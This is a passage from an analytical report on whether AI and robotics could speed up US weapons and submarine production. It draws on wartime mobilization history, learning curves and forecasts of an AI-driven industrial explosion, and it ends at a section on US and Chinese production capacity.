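The order of work matters especially in a submarine because the hull gets more crowded as workers fill it with equipment. A pipe that takes an hour to fit in an open section may take much longer to fit behind a cabinet. Rear Admiral Jonathan Rucker, who runs the attack submarine programs, has said late parts force the yards to build out of sequence, which he called "not efficient".

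The first Columbia submarine shows how much a good planning decision might help. The builders brought all of its major sections to Groton by November 2025, ahead of schedule, because workers there had time to spare. They expect this to bring delivery forward by more than a year and to free space at the other yards for the next two boats. No public evidence connects the decision to Ship OS, but a system that tracks every yard could suggest similar moves.

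GAO is not yet convinced. The sections arrived unfinished, so workers in Groton have to do jobs that weren't planned for that yard, possibly out of sequence and in tight spaces. Much of the test plan is also still changing. The program will not change its official estimate of March 2029 until the builders show consistent improvement. A plan that looks efficient on a screen can fail if it underestimates how hard it is to work inside a nearly closed hull.

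Ship OS also depends on the quality of its data. Jason Potter, then the Navy's acting acquisition chief, said the yards' data came in "all different forms and all different systems". The Columbia program has a 3D model of some systems but plans neither a digital twin nor a digital thread, so software may lack an exact record of what is already inside a compartment.

A Navy spokesperson quoted in *Navy Partners With Palantir for $448 Million AI Submarine Shipbuilding Deal* said that the system forecasts bottlenecks "weeks in advance". That is enough time to move a crew to other work, but far too little to replace a valve that takes a year to make.

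### New workers, robots and a new yard

AI might help more by making inexperienced workers competent sooner. A headset or tablet could show a new pipefitter the next step, check a measurement and warn about a common mistake. Forecasts of fully automated industry often rely on AI directing unskilled workers in this way. This would be difficult in a shipyard, because much of a welder's skill is manual, but even a modest reduction in errors would be useful.

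Suppose guidance for workers cut the share of failed welds from 20 to 10 percent, and better sequencing saved another 5 percent of the hours. The same workforce could then do about 18 percent more work, according to the rework formula. If all of the work responded like welding, the Virginia-class rate would rise from 1.15 to about 1.36 submarines a year. Reaching two a year requires a 74 percent increase.

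Robots could add labor rather than only help existing workers get more done. They are best suited to long, regular welds on open sections in a workshop, where they have room to move and the parts are where they were programmed to be. Inside a crowded hull, they would have to work around pipes that differ slightly from the drawings. Path Robotics showed a doglike robot with a welding torch on its head at a naval trade show in April 2026, according to a photo in Breaking Defense. That display is very weak evidence about submarine production, and the Navy would have to qualify the welding process before relying on it.

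Inspection may be an easier place to start. AI could examine X-ray or ultrasonic images of a weld within minutes, so a welder could repair any fault before other workers installed equipment over it. This would not reduce the number of bad welds, but each would cause less delay.

The Navy also plans to move work away from the crowded yards, raising the share of shipbuilding done at other sites from about 10 percent to as much as 50 percent. In October 2026 Anduril, the missile maker, promised $3.7 billion for a new yard in Maryland that will build components for Virginia-class submarines (Gomes and Tiwary, 2026, *Anduril, US Navy invest $6.6 billion to boost submarine parts production*). The Navy added a contract worth up to $2.9 billion, with payments that depend on what the yard produces.

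Anduril calls this a "software-defined shipyard". Starting from scratch should make automation easier, since the company can arrange the building around its machines and collect consistent data from the first day. But it has never built submarine sections, and its new yard will need skilled workers from the same limited pool. Oakley warns that many suppliers that could take on such work have their own workforce and infrastructure problems, which could make it hard to produce good parts on time.

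### Finishing the design before building

Faster design could also help the yards by letting the Navy finish more of a ship's design before construction starts. Oakley found that commercial companies typically design and deliver large, complex ships within about four years of signing a contract, while the Navy commonly takes more than a decade. Commercial ships are simpler than warships, but their builders also finish the design before they start construction, which the Navy often doesn't do. It began building the Constellation-class frigate with an incomplete design, and more than three years later the basic layout of the ship's systems was only 87 percent finished. In November 2025 the Navy stopped work on four of the six frigates it had ordered.

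If AI can finish a detailed design in months, the Navy will have less reason to start construction before it is done, and workers will spend less time redoing finished work. For a new class of submarine, this could save more skilled labor than Ship OS does.

The SSN(X) will be the first new American attack submarine design in over 25 years. The Navy is looking into using AI to help design it, according to Shephard's *US Navy weighs “Super Intelligence” role in designing a quieter SSN(X)*, and could buy the first boat as early as 2040. Even if AI finished the design ten years sooner, the yards would probably have no room to build it, because at the present rate they will still be working in 2046 on the Virginia-class submarines already on order.

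## US war production, 1940 to 1945: how fast a whole economy can convert

The Second World War is the best evidence of how fast weapons production can grow without AI when money is almost unlimited and weapons come before everything else. American shipyards grew from 168,000 workers in June 1940 to 1,723,000 in December 1943, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Employment, Production, and Conditions of Work in Shipyards* (1945). By comparison, the US Navy now estimates that it needs 25,000 more skilled shipbuilding workers a year, and it is struggling to find them. By the start of 1944, the United States was devoting 70 percent of its manufacturing capacity to military goods, according to Hacker's *Arsenal of Democracy* (2025), a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank. Hacker argues that pride in the achievement has obscured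 how long it took.

### From the first orders to peak output

The expansion began with foreign money. Britain and France were rearming, and in 1938 they ordered five times as many American aircraft as the US government did. They also paid for some new American factories, including aircraft engine plants. Manufacturers needed about two years to fill these orders and had delivered only a fraction of the aircraft when Germany invaded France in May 1940.

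| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1938 | British and French aircraft orders far exceed American ones |
| May 1940 | President Roosevelt calls for 50,000 military aircraft |
| June 1940 | The Army adopts a $6 billion munitions program, including factories to equip four million men |
| End of 1940 | 22 ammunition plants are under construction |
| December 1941 | Japan attacks Pearl Harbor; 57 percent of the War Department's new plant construction is complete |
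| February 1942 | The government stops civilian car production |
| Summer 1942 | The main phase of plant construction ends |
| Late 1943 to 1944 | Deliveries of most munitions peak |

Army planners had assumed that mobilization would take 18 months. It took about 40, from the munitions program of June 1940 to peak production in the fall of 1943. Hacker calls this roughly two and a half years, but his dates are more than three years apart. The first 18 months came before Pearl Harbor. If the United States had started on the day of the attack and moved at the same pace, production would have peaked around April 1945, a month before Germany surrendered. Mobilization would probably have gone somewhat faster, since the attack ended most of the political opposition, but the factories would still have taken time to build.

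Through 1942 the Army spent about $3 billion on more than 60 ammunition plants, which it owned and private companies operated. It chose the companies for their management rather than their experience with explosives. Quaker Oats, for example, loaded bombs and shells. A shell-loading plant took nine months on average to build. By comparison, the new loading plant in Camden, Arkansas, took 26 months from first contract to opening, though the nine months may not be counted from first contract.

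Planning before the war saved some time. The War Department surveyed factories and studied how they would make particular weapons, and Army officials later estimated that the studies saved at least three months. From 1938 the department also placed small "educational orders", which let a factory buy tools and practice making a weapon. Winchester estimated that such orders for the M1 rifle saved it a year. These are rough estimates for different products, but practice seems to have saved more time than the studies did, and AI could replace the studies more easily than the practice.

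### Machine tools and priorities

Machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, cut metal into precise shapes. They were an early bottleneck because every new arms factory needed them and only a fairly small industry made them. That industry also needed machine tools to expand, so it had to choose between delivering tools now and keeping some to make more later.

Suppose toolmakers own 1,000 machines, each of which can make one new machine a year. If they sell everything they make, they deliver 3,000 machines in three years. If they keep the first year's output and use it to make more, they deliver nothing that year but 2,000 machines in each of the next two, for a total of 4,000. The second plan matches the first by the end of the second year and delivers more after that, so it is better if the customer can wait.

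The United States made a similar choice about munitions, building new plants before getting the most out of the old ones, and critics in Congress attacked the Army for it. Germany and Japan put more effort into existing factories, which gave them more weapons early but limited their later growth. The United States had shortages of almost everything in 1942, but it could accept them because its factories were out of the enemy's reach and its allies were doing much of the fighting.

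To distribute scarce tools and materials, the government gave orders priority ratings, and suppliers had to fill the highest-rated orders first. But ratings could not prevent shortages. If top-rated orders needed 150 tonnes of copper and suppliers had 100, some customers with top ratings still got too little. Copper shortages left many new ammunition plants running well below capacity. Because the ratings had not been enough, in 1942 the War Production Board, the civilian agency that directed industry, introduced the Controlled Materials Plan to allocate raw materials centrally.

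AI could do this kind of work much faster than wartime officials could. With accurate data on stocks, factories and orders, a computer can work out an allocation in minutes and revise it whenever something changes. But officials often lacked accurate data. Before the war, planners estimated that equipping an army of four million for two years would take 25,000 tons of copper. According to Hacker, the real requirement was almost ten million tons. Early in the mobilization, the Army's ordnance chief complained that requirements for most items had changed at least seven times in 15 months. One reason was that the government had not yet settled on a strategy.

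Better forecasts of ammunition use might have been more valuable. American factories made 21 million tons of ammunition during the war. Only half of it went overseas, and troops fired less than a quarter of that half in combat. Yet in late 1944 the Army in Europe had to ration heavy artillery shells. It had cut their production after troops fired fewer than expected in earlier campaigns, and then needed time to restore capacity. An AI system trained on data from the same campaigns might have made the same mistake, but it could have estimated how long restoring production would take.

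### Willow Run: 35 months to one bomber an hour

The Ford Motor Company built the Willow Run plant in Michigan to make the B-24, a four-engine bomber, on an assembly line, and promised one bomber an hour. Most of the dates and employment figures below come from *Chronology*, a timeline of the plant and its workers' housing. The November 1941 date comes from a local newspaper history by Sherman.

| Date | Event | Months since groundbreaking |
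|---|---|---|
| April 18, 1941 | Groundbreaking | 0 |
| November 1941 | Production work begins | 7 |
| September 10, 1942 | First B-24 | 17 |
| June 1943 | Employment peaks at 42,506 | 26 |
| March 1944 | Peak production | 35 |

According to The Henry Ford museum's web page *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, the plant's best month was April 1944, when workers built 453 bombers in 468 hours, or one every 62 minutes. Ford went from an empty field to this rate in slightly less time than the Mesquite plant in Texas spent trying, without success, to make an acceptable shell body.

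Ford built its first B-24 bomber quickly but took another 18 months to ramp up production. Its methods depended on a fixed design, and each change to the B-24 required slow, expensive updates to the assembly line, according to *Willow Run Bomber Plant*. The Army released eight design changes between September 1940 and December 1941 alone, according to The Washtenaw Voice's *Ypsilanti's oldest claim to fame*.

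Labor was also a problem because there was too little housing near the plant. In August 1942 the police evicted some workers who were camping nearby in unsanitary conditions, and the first public housing for workers did not open until February 1943. In April 1943 Ford agreed to move some of the work to other manufacturers, but in August the Army Air Forces were still confronting the company about missed schedules. By June 1944 employment at the plant had fallen by a third from its peak, partly because other firms had taken over some of the work.

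AI could have done much of the drafting. Ford's engineers spent four months on drawings, producing five miles of blueprints a day, and nearly 1,000 people worked around the clock to design the tooling. If all four months were on the critical path and AI had eliminated them, the plant would have reached full rate after 31 months instead of 35. AI could also have redrawn the tooling within hours of each design change, but workers would still have had to cut new hard steel dies, which Ford used to shape the aluminum parts. AI might have saved more time by forecasting how many fewer bombers Ford would build because of each change, if that had persuaded the Army to make fewer changes.

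### Liberty ships and the learning curve

The Liberty ship was a plain cargo ship, 441 feet long, designed for mass production. American yards had delivered 2,502 of them by the end of 1944. The Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded how much labor each ship took and how many days passed from laying the keel, the first step of assembly, to delivery. The first three rows of the table are averages for the nine yards that built at least 100 ships, and the last two are for the four yards that built more than 300.

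| Ships, in order of delivery at each yard | Labor hours per ship | Days from keel to delivery |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1,067,000 | 205 |
| 41–50 | 663,000 | 59 |
| 91–100 | 540,000 | 51 |
| 191–200 | 396,000 | 32 |
| 291–300 | 384,000 | 36 |

From the middle of the first group to the middle of the third, a yard's cumulative output doubled about 4.1 times. If each doubling multiplies the labor per ship by r, then:

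540,000 / 1,067,000 = r^4.1, so r ≈ 0.85

This is an 85 percent learning curve.

Building time fell by three quarters over the same ships, while labor hours fell by only half. The yards put about 5,200 labor hours a day into each early ship and 10,600 into each later one. They could do this partly because they built large sections, such as whole deckhouses, in nearby workshops. Some of that work happened before the keel was laid, so it counts toward the labor hours but not the building time. The time from first work to delivery therefore fell by less than the building time in the table.

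Practice explains only part of the improvement. The most efficient yards had plenty of space, welded their ships instead of riveting them, and used cranes that could lift 80 tons instead of the usual 20. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (2001) collected new data on the yards' equipment and found that including it changed the estimated rate of learning. He also found evidence that some of the productivity gain came from building lower-quality ships. The 85 percent curve therefore probably overstates what workers and managers learned from practice alone.

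If AI had let each of the nine yards start at the efficiency it reached on ships 41 to 50, a yard would have saved about 7 million hours over its first 40 ships, enough labor for ten more. This is an optimistic limit, because AI could not have supplied the cranes or given new welders manual skill. But some experience carries over to a new design. The first 16 ships of one version of the Victory, a faster successor to the Liberty ship, took an average of 668,000 hours each, about half as many as the first ten Liberty ships at all the yards.

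### How fast production grew

In a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière compare how fast production grew before and after a sudden rise in demand. A multiplier of 2 means output doubles every year. The last column converts their multipliers into doubling times. FPV drones are small drones that a pilot steers through a video link.

| Product | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Doubling time after |
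|---|---|---|---|
| US fighters, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1.0 | 4.65 | 5 months |
| FPV drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 30 months |
| US and EU shells, war in Ukraine | About 1.0 | 1.7 | 16 months |

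Denain and Rivière conclude that in the most comparable cases, the shock raised the yearly multiplier by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2, and that the faster growth can last for years if demand does. The range excludes synthetic rubber, which started from almost nothing and took four years to become an industry despite government money. They caution that the comparable cases show only that growth this fast is physically possible, not which part or factory would limit it. The multipliers also don't show the initial wait for a new factory, which was 17 months at Willow Run.

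The planned expansion of PAC-3 MSE production is slow by these standards. Going from 600 interceptors a year to 2,000 in four years requires output to grow about 35% a year. If output grew as fast as wartime fighter production did, the same increase would take about 14 months. But the government has not mobilized the economy to build interceptors, so this comparison does not show how much faster they could be built.

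### Does the comparison hold today?

In 1940 the United States had a lot of unused labor and industrial capacity. The Depression had cut manufacturing output by a third, and steelmakers were producing less than half as much as in 1929. Some of the wartime growth therefore came from putting people and machines back to work, which is much quicker than training new workers and building new machines. Today's missile makers have less to restart, because they got rid of spare capacity when nobody paid them to keep it.

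The United States also had a larger share of the world's civilian industry to convert than it does now. It made almost a third of the world's manufactured goods in the late 1930s and makes about 16 percent today. When the government stopped civilian car production, it freed tens of thousands of subcontractors to make weapon parts. Car manufacturers went on to make almost 90 percent of the bombs that American aircraft dropped. But conversion reduced productivity at first, while workers got used to the new products.

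Most of those bombs were metal cases filled with explosive, and the fuze was the hardest part to make. The aircraft carried the engines and navigation equipment, and could usually fly again. A modern missile has its own engine, sensors and guidance computer, and every shot destroys them. The torpedo was probably the closest wartime equivalent, and some torpedoes took longer to make than the patrol boats that carried them. According to Hacker, Lockheed Martin's Australian branch estimates that it may need five to ten years to develop the capacity to make seekers for GMLRS rockets in Australia.

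More money and urgency would still help. During the Second World War the United States invested $25 to $27 billion in new production capacity, equal to nearly three quarters of the value of all the plant and equipment its manufacturers owned in 1939. No current munitions program comes close to that scale. But according to a 1982 Pentagon exercise described by Loidolt, even a six-month surge would have added almost nothing to output, because of long lead times for components, scarce equipment and reliance on sole suppliers.

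Some conditions are better now, because the United States already has running production lines for most of its missiles, while in 1940 it had to create much of its munitions industry. Hacker also thinks that automation, 3D printing and simpler designs could raise output. Wartime manufacturers cut the labor needed for a 20 mm cannon from 132 hours to 35 by improving how they made it.

Hacker concludes that the wartime mobilization is more useful as an aspiration than as a model. That seems right for complex interceptors such as the PAC-3 MSE, but the mobilization is a better model for the cheap cruise missiles now entering production. A converted car-parts factory could plausibly make their wings and fuselages, especially if AI adapted the design to machines the factory already had. Converting one to make their jet engines and seekers would be much harder.

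## Forecasts of fully automated industry: could AI remove the limits themselves?

American shipyards grew tenfold during the Second World War because about 1.5 million more people went to work in them. Every expansion described so far has had to wait while companies found and trained workers. If AI could control robots well enough to do any job in a factory, the robots could build more factories and more robots without that wait. Some researchers call the resulting growth an "industrial explosion". This possibility is the best argument that the delays in weapons production are temporary, because such growth would shorten the physical stages of production.

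The idea has a basis in ordinary economics. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, found that even a simple model gives growth of more than 30 percent a year if an AI that replaces a worker is cheap enough to run. At 30 percent a year, output doubles about every 2.6 years. Newer forecasts estimate the speed of growth from the robots and factories themselves.

### AI directing people

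In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe three stages: AI directing human workers, robot factories that build more robot factories, and very small machines that copy themselves even faster. They call their paper a rough research note and are less confident than usual in its methods.

At first, people would still do the physical work. They might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI system could watch them, advise them as they worked and coordinate them with everyone else on the project. This needs no new robots, so it could start soonest. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the gain by multiplying three factors:

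2 (better workers) × 3 (better-run firms) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12

They round this to about tenfold and think it could happen within a few years. The factor for workers comes from studies in which the best people in a firm produced 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker. The factor for firms compares the most productive firms with average ones. The last factor assumes that many office workers take manual jobs after AI replaces them.

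Tenfold is probably too high for weapons. A top firm is productive partly because it has good workers, so multiplying the first two factors counts some of the gain twice. The firm may also have better machines, which advice cannot supply. The only US-based source of ammonium perchlorate for rocket motors could not make ten times as much with its existing equipment, even with better operators. Former office workers would need years to become pipefitters, even with a good AI instructor.

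Even a much smaller gain would matter. The submarine yards need to raise production of Virginia-class boats by 74 percent to reach the Navy's target of two a year. If workers directed by AI only doubled their output, and the supply of parts kept pace, the yards would exceed that target.

### Where the one-year doubling time comes from

Davidson and Hadshar expect that once robots can do all the physical work, the number of robots will at first double about every year, a figure they reach in two ways.

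The method they trust more compares what factories produce with what factories cost. In 2022, US manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (The paper prints both figures in billions, which must be a slip.) If all that value took the form of new buildings and equipment, manufacturers could replace everything they own in:

5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

Complex factories often take more than a year to build and robots cost money, which would lengthen this doubling time, but automated factories can also run day and night. Davidson and Hadshar think these effects roughly cancel out or shorten it slightly. They think very capable AI management might then cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to about a year or less.

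Their other method is to estimate how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours and, with good AI control, do twice as much per hour, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

But that price assumes the manufacturer spreads the cost of its factory over many years. If it normally does so over ten years, but the number of robots has to double in one, the price of each robot must cover ten times as much of the factory's cost. Building factories in weeks would also be very expensive. These corrections raise the estimated doubling time to between one and two years. Cheap AI labor in design and management might then halve the cost of a robot and bring the doubling time back to about a year.

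Both estimates depend heavily on how much AI improves management, which nobody has measured for AI this capable. They also assume that factories put everything they make into further growth. The paper's main text gives a doubling time on the order of a year, but its appendix concludes that "a few years" is likely. For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, and production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has at times doubled about every two years.

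Learning curves would then speed up the growth. If robots become half as expensive to make, the same factories can produce twice as many, so Davidson and Hadshar assume that the growth rate doubles. In the economy as a whole, costs halve after about three doublings of production. If the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, and so on:

3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 years

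Mathematically, the number of robots becomes infinite within six years, but energy, materials or the time needed to put up a building would slow the growth long before that. Costs may also fall more slowly, since on the Liberty ships' 85 percent curve the labor per ship halves only after about 4.3 doublings of cumulative output. Davidson and Hadshar allow for this with a range of one to five doublings.

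The last stage of Davidson and Hadshar's forecast depends on machines much smaller than today's robots. Smaller organisms reproduce faster. In good conditions, rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the fastest robots might eventually double in days or weeks. This is the weakest part of the forecast, because fruit flies make only more fruit flies, from food that other organisms have made. A machine useful to an arms industry would also have to make seekers and rocket motors, or the machines that make them.

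### The input-output estimate

Comparing the value of factories with their output doesn't show whether mines, power plants and builders could keep up. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) tries to answer that question using US government records of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, assumes that such AI exists and can control robots, but that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017.

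The economist Wassily Leontief developed this kind of analysis in the 1930s, and American military planners later used it to study how fast industry could remobilize. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest growth such an economy could sustain. In simplified form, the calculation looks for the largest growth rate g that satisfies:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x is the output of every industry. A is what each industry uses up in materials, energy and services, D is what it needs to replace worn-out equipment, and K is the equipment and buildings it needs for each dollar of output. In this model, all output goes to running, repairing and expanding the economy. The solution gives both the growth rate and the mix of industries that achieves it.

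An invented economy with a single industry shows how this works. Suppose it produces $100 of goods a year with $80 of equipment, uses up $45 in materials and energy, and spends $7 on replacements. It has $48 left to buy more equipment:

g = 48/80 = 0.6 a year

doubling time = ln 2 / 0.6 ≈ 1.2 years

A real economy grows far more slowly because it would not have enough workers for so many new factories. According to Binder, Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

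*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, the technical account of the model, adds the complications one at a time. The table shows some of the paper's growth rates, converted to doubling times.

| Assumptions | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Free labor, plants working their current hours | 1.1 years |
| Robots and computers at realistic cost | 1.2 years |
| The same, with plants on emergency working hours | 11 months |
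| The same, with construction delays and costlier mining and energy | 1.2 years |
| The same, with people consuming part of the output | 2.2 years |

The results for other industrial countries are similar, so they do not depend on anything peculiar to the United States. Binder's article says that a tenfold increase in the price of robots and computing would make little difference, but in *Part 1* that increase lengthens the doubling time from about 1.2 years to just over two, at current working hours.

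This estimate agrees with Davidson and Hadshar's, but the two are not fully independent. Both use American government data on equipment costs and start from an economy in which AI can already do everything.

### Slow first doublings

The one-year figure describes an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The United States now makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models the shift from the current mix to the right one, using energy output as the best single measure of the economy's size. If half of output goes into investment and new capital takes half a year to become productive, energy output doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again in another 2.3. With less investment and slower construction, the first doubling can take almost seven years.

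These times are still short by historical standards, but they may be optimistic. The model calculates the best possible path, as if one planner with perfect information chose every investment, and it starts with automation that already works everywhere. However, companies would probably start building robots and chip plants on a large scale before AI could do every job, which would shorten the transition.

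Arms makers might even find production harder in the first years than it is today. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise at first. Missile makers would then compete with robot makers for motors, chips and machine tools.

A government would have to choose between using its factories to make weapons and using them to build more factories, much as toolmakers in 1940 could deliver their machines or keep some to make more. If capacity doubles every year, a government that starts with one factory and puts off making missiles for three years will have eight factories instead of one. A government that expects peace for a decade should therefore delay most of its weapons production, but one that fears a war in two years cannot wait, and its economy will grow more slowly as a result.

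### Robots made by people

People have to build the first few million robots before robots can build more. Denain and Rivière, whose wartime production figures appear in the previous section, estimate how fast people could do this. They assume that ordinary engineers, managers and workers run the factories, and they mostly leave out any help from robots.

Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output has been doubling every six months, but from a tiny base. Many buyers want the robots for research or marketing rather than work. Building a new robot factory in China usually takes 10 to 12 months, or six to nine at best. In most Western countries it takes two years or more, although converting a car plant can take as little as six to ten months.

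Forecasters rely heavily on one example, Tesla's car factory in Shanghai. *Part 1* says that it took 168 days to build, Denain and Rivière count eight months from groundbreaking to trial production, and MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give ten months. The three figures probably use different end points. The factory's build time is a reasonable guide for factories that assemble robots, but a poor one for explosives plants like the one in Kentucky, which should take 51 months.

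Most robot parts are plentiful. The exception is the precision reducer, a set of gears between a motor and a joint that trades speed for force. The humanoid that Denain and Rivière use as their example needs six planetary reducers, one of the main types, and the world makes about three million a year:

3,000,000 / 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

That is about 30 times the output of 2025, but only if no other users get any of these reducers. Robots with more dexterous hands might need three times as many reducers, or more. Manufacturers can expand production, since making reducers doesn't require clean rooms or the extreme precision needed for computer chips.

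Denain and Rivière think that if AI makes humanoid robots very useful at the end of 2027 and demand becomes almost unlimited, manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, but more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. Reaching 10 million would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with about 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 operating staff.

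The robot count in *Part 2* passes 20 million in about its fourth year, which is roughly compatible with the higher estimates. The world had about five million industrial robots installed by 2025, according to Deloitte, but most are fixed machines. Better AI could make these more flexible, but it would not enable them to move through a submarine and install pipes.

### From the first robots to more missiles

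To estimate how long all this would take to affect weapons, suppose AI can suddenly control robots well enough to do any factory job, but the world has only 16,000 suitable robots and that number doubles every year. According to *Part 1*, a robot that works around the clock replaces about four people. The table shows how many doublings it would take to replace three workforces. The first two workforces come from earlier sections, and the last is invented.

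| Workforce | People | Robots needed | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra shipbuilding workers the Navy wants over a decade | 250,000 | 62,500 | 2.0 |
| US shipyards at their wartime peak | 1,723,000 | 431,000 | 4.8 |
| An arms industry on a war footing | 10 million | 2.5 million | 7.3 |

At one doubling a year, robots would match the wartime shipyards after almost five years. Factories run by people would do so sooner, since at the rates that Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable by the end of 2030, they would build 431,000 humanoids in two to four months. Robots' ability to copy themselves therefore matters less at the start than people often imagine, but much more once there are millions of them.

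A single missile program would need far fewer robots. PAC-3 MSE production is planned to rise from 600 interceptors a year to 2,000. At $3.3 million each, the extra 1,400 would cost about $4.6 billion a year, less than 0.2 percent of the value that American manufacturers add annually, so industry as a whole would not have to double. The delay would come from setting up the factories that make interceptors and their parts.

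The next table gives a rough timetable for one new production line. The current times are close to those in earlier sections, and the last column assumes that AI and robots halve each of them.

| Step | Current pace | Twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Build the plants | 24 months | 12 months |
| Qualify materials and processes | 18 months | 9 months |
| Make the first missiles | 24 months | 12 months |
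| Total | 66 months | 33 months |

Some of these steps would overlap, but the manufacturer might also wait a year or more for its first capable robots. Weapons output would therefore probably change noticeably about four to six and a half years after AI learned to control such robots. Until then, a country at war would fight mostly with weapons it already had or had already ordered. If the number of robots doubled every year, it would grow between 16-fold and 90-fold over that period. Output could then rise very quickly, because the same robots could build second and third production lines.

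### Will robots be good enough?

All these forecasts start when AI can do physical work, which may be much later than when it can do office work. Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people find easy, such as picking up a cup, are often hard for machines. In a numerical example in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), AI automates a cognitive task after about 11.5 years and a physical one after about 92.

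The 80-year gap assumes that replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as replacing an hour of cognitive work, and that the world's computing power grows by only 22 percent a year. If computing power doubled every year instead, the physical task could be automated after about 27 years and the cognitive one after a little over three. That would still leave more than 20 years in which a state could have AI that does excellent design work but no robots that can weld. The factor of ten million was chosen for the example rather than measured.

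Binder expects a much smaller gap because robot bodies are already good enough. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons now operate through robots. Those machines lacked only a cheap controller. Software can also make up for simple hardware, as in current robots that can fold laundry with ordinary cameras and basic grippers.

This argument is persuasive for many factory jobs, but less so for work inside a submarine or the final assembly of a live interceptor, where a robot that succeeds 99 times in 100 may be worse than no robot. In reply to a similar objection, Binder argues that a few leftover human tasks would not stop growth. If people still had to do one task in twenty, everyone could move to that task, and output could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. But that works only if they can learn the task, and the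 jobs that are hardest to automate may also take people the longest to learn.

### Permits, mines and power

Permits delayed the rocket motor plant in Arkansas, and they could also slow a robot economy, which would need thousands of new plants. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that slow permits would then severely hold back a country's economy and military. If even one country waived permits and grew as fast as it could, it would soon have most of the world's industry, which would give other countries a strong reason to do the same.

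That reply explains why governments would eventually change the rules, but not how soon. Binder treats a few years of slow adoption as negligible, because nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He is right for a forecast of the century, but a delay of a few years could determine whether a defense ministry that needs interceptors in three years gets them in time.

Metals are unlikely to stop the first few doublings. Mining accounts for only about 1 percent of output, according to Binder, so even large cost increases would do little to slow growth. Copper is one of the harder cases. Doubling the economy would require another 800 million tonnes, about as much as people have mined in all of history. *Part 1* forecasts that miners will need two to three times as much equipment per tonne over the first several doublings. Aluminum can replace copper in many uses, though it takes up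 more space. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that using solar panels to raise the world's energy consumption a hundredfold would take about 20 billion tons of copper, three times the reserves and estimated resources. But a hundredfold increase is more than six doublings away, and they expect better mining or substitutes by then.

Energy is a more serious limit. It is the slowest essential sector to double its output in *Part 2*, because power plants cost a lot to build for what they produce. Oil would run short after about two doublings of the economy. Binder expects an economy that replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants to double closer to every two years than every year. More generally, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, no economy can keep growing faster than its slowest essential sector can reproduce its own equipment, including everything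 its suppliers need.

### What 402 industries leave out

The input-output tables have a larger weakness for weapons. Even with 402 industries, they group thousands of products together. They can show that the chemical industry has room to grow, but not that the United States has only one domestic source of ammonium perchlorate. They also measure products in dollars, so they don't show when a ten-dollar part with a single supplier could delay a missile worth millions.

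Commenters on *Part 1* raised this problem for advanced chips, which robots and AI both need. The reply was that chips are a small part of all the equipment required and that factories can make up for long lead times by starting more chips earlier, but that a bottleneck might still be hidden inside a larger sector. Reducers are a similar case, because the industry is tiny and Denain and Rivière found the limit only by counting the parts of a robot.

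Such shortages can usually be fixed. L3Harris, for example, fixed one by paying for new tooling at its supplier of motor cases. Fixing them would be cheaper in an economy full of capable robots, and AI could look for hundreds of them at once. But it would still take time to find each shortage, build new capacity and show that the new part works.

### Qualification with unlimited labor

The growth model includes delays for construction and equipment. It leaves out qualification because most goods don't need it, although weapons do. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss a similar problem in scientific research, where some experiments have to be run one after another. They argue that AI could choose the most informative experiments, replace some with simulations and use robots to run many of the others at the same time.

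Fully automated industry would help programs like the T-7A trainer a great deal. Robots could build more test aircraft, spare parts, sled tracks and climate chambers, and AI could analyze the data overnight. With 30 sled tracks, engineers could spend just one day running all 30 tests needed to directly check the ejection seat's injury limit.

Some waiting would remain. Suppose a new propellant ingredient has to spend 1,000 hours in a hot chamber, or about six weeks. A hundred chambers let engineers test a hundred samples, but each sample still takes six weeks. If the ingredient fails twice, and every new version takes two weeks to prepare, three rounds take:

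3 × (6 + 2) = 24 weeks

One small American supplier expects to need 18 to 24 months to qualify a binder for rocket motors and begin deliveries. Full automation might cut qualification from years to months. To go much faster, officials would have to accept a shorter test or rely on a simulation instead, and they would have the least evidence to justify either choice when the material is new.

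## The United States and China: a lead in AI against a lead in production

How long a weapon takes to build matters less than how far a rival gets in the meantime. The United States is ahead of China in AI, but its arms factories are slow and its missile stocks are low after the war with Iran. Even a large lead in AI could give the United States little military advantage if China learned to use the same AI before the new American weapons arrived, or could build weapons faster.

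### What each country can build

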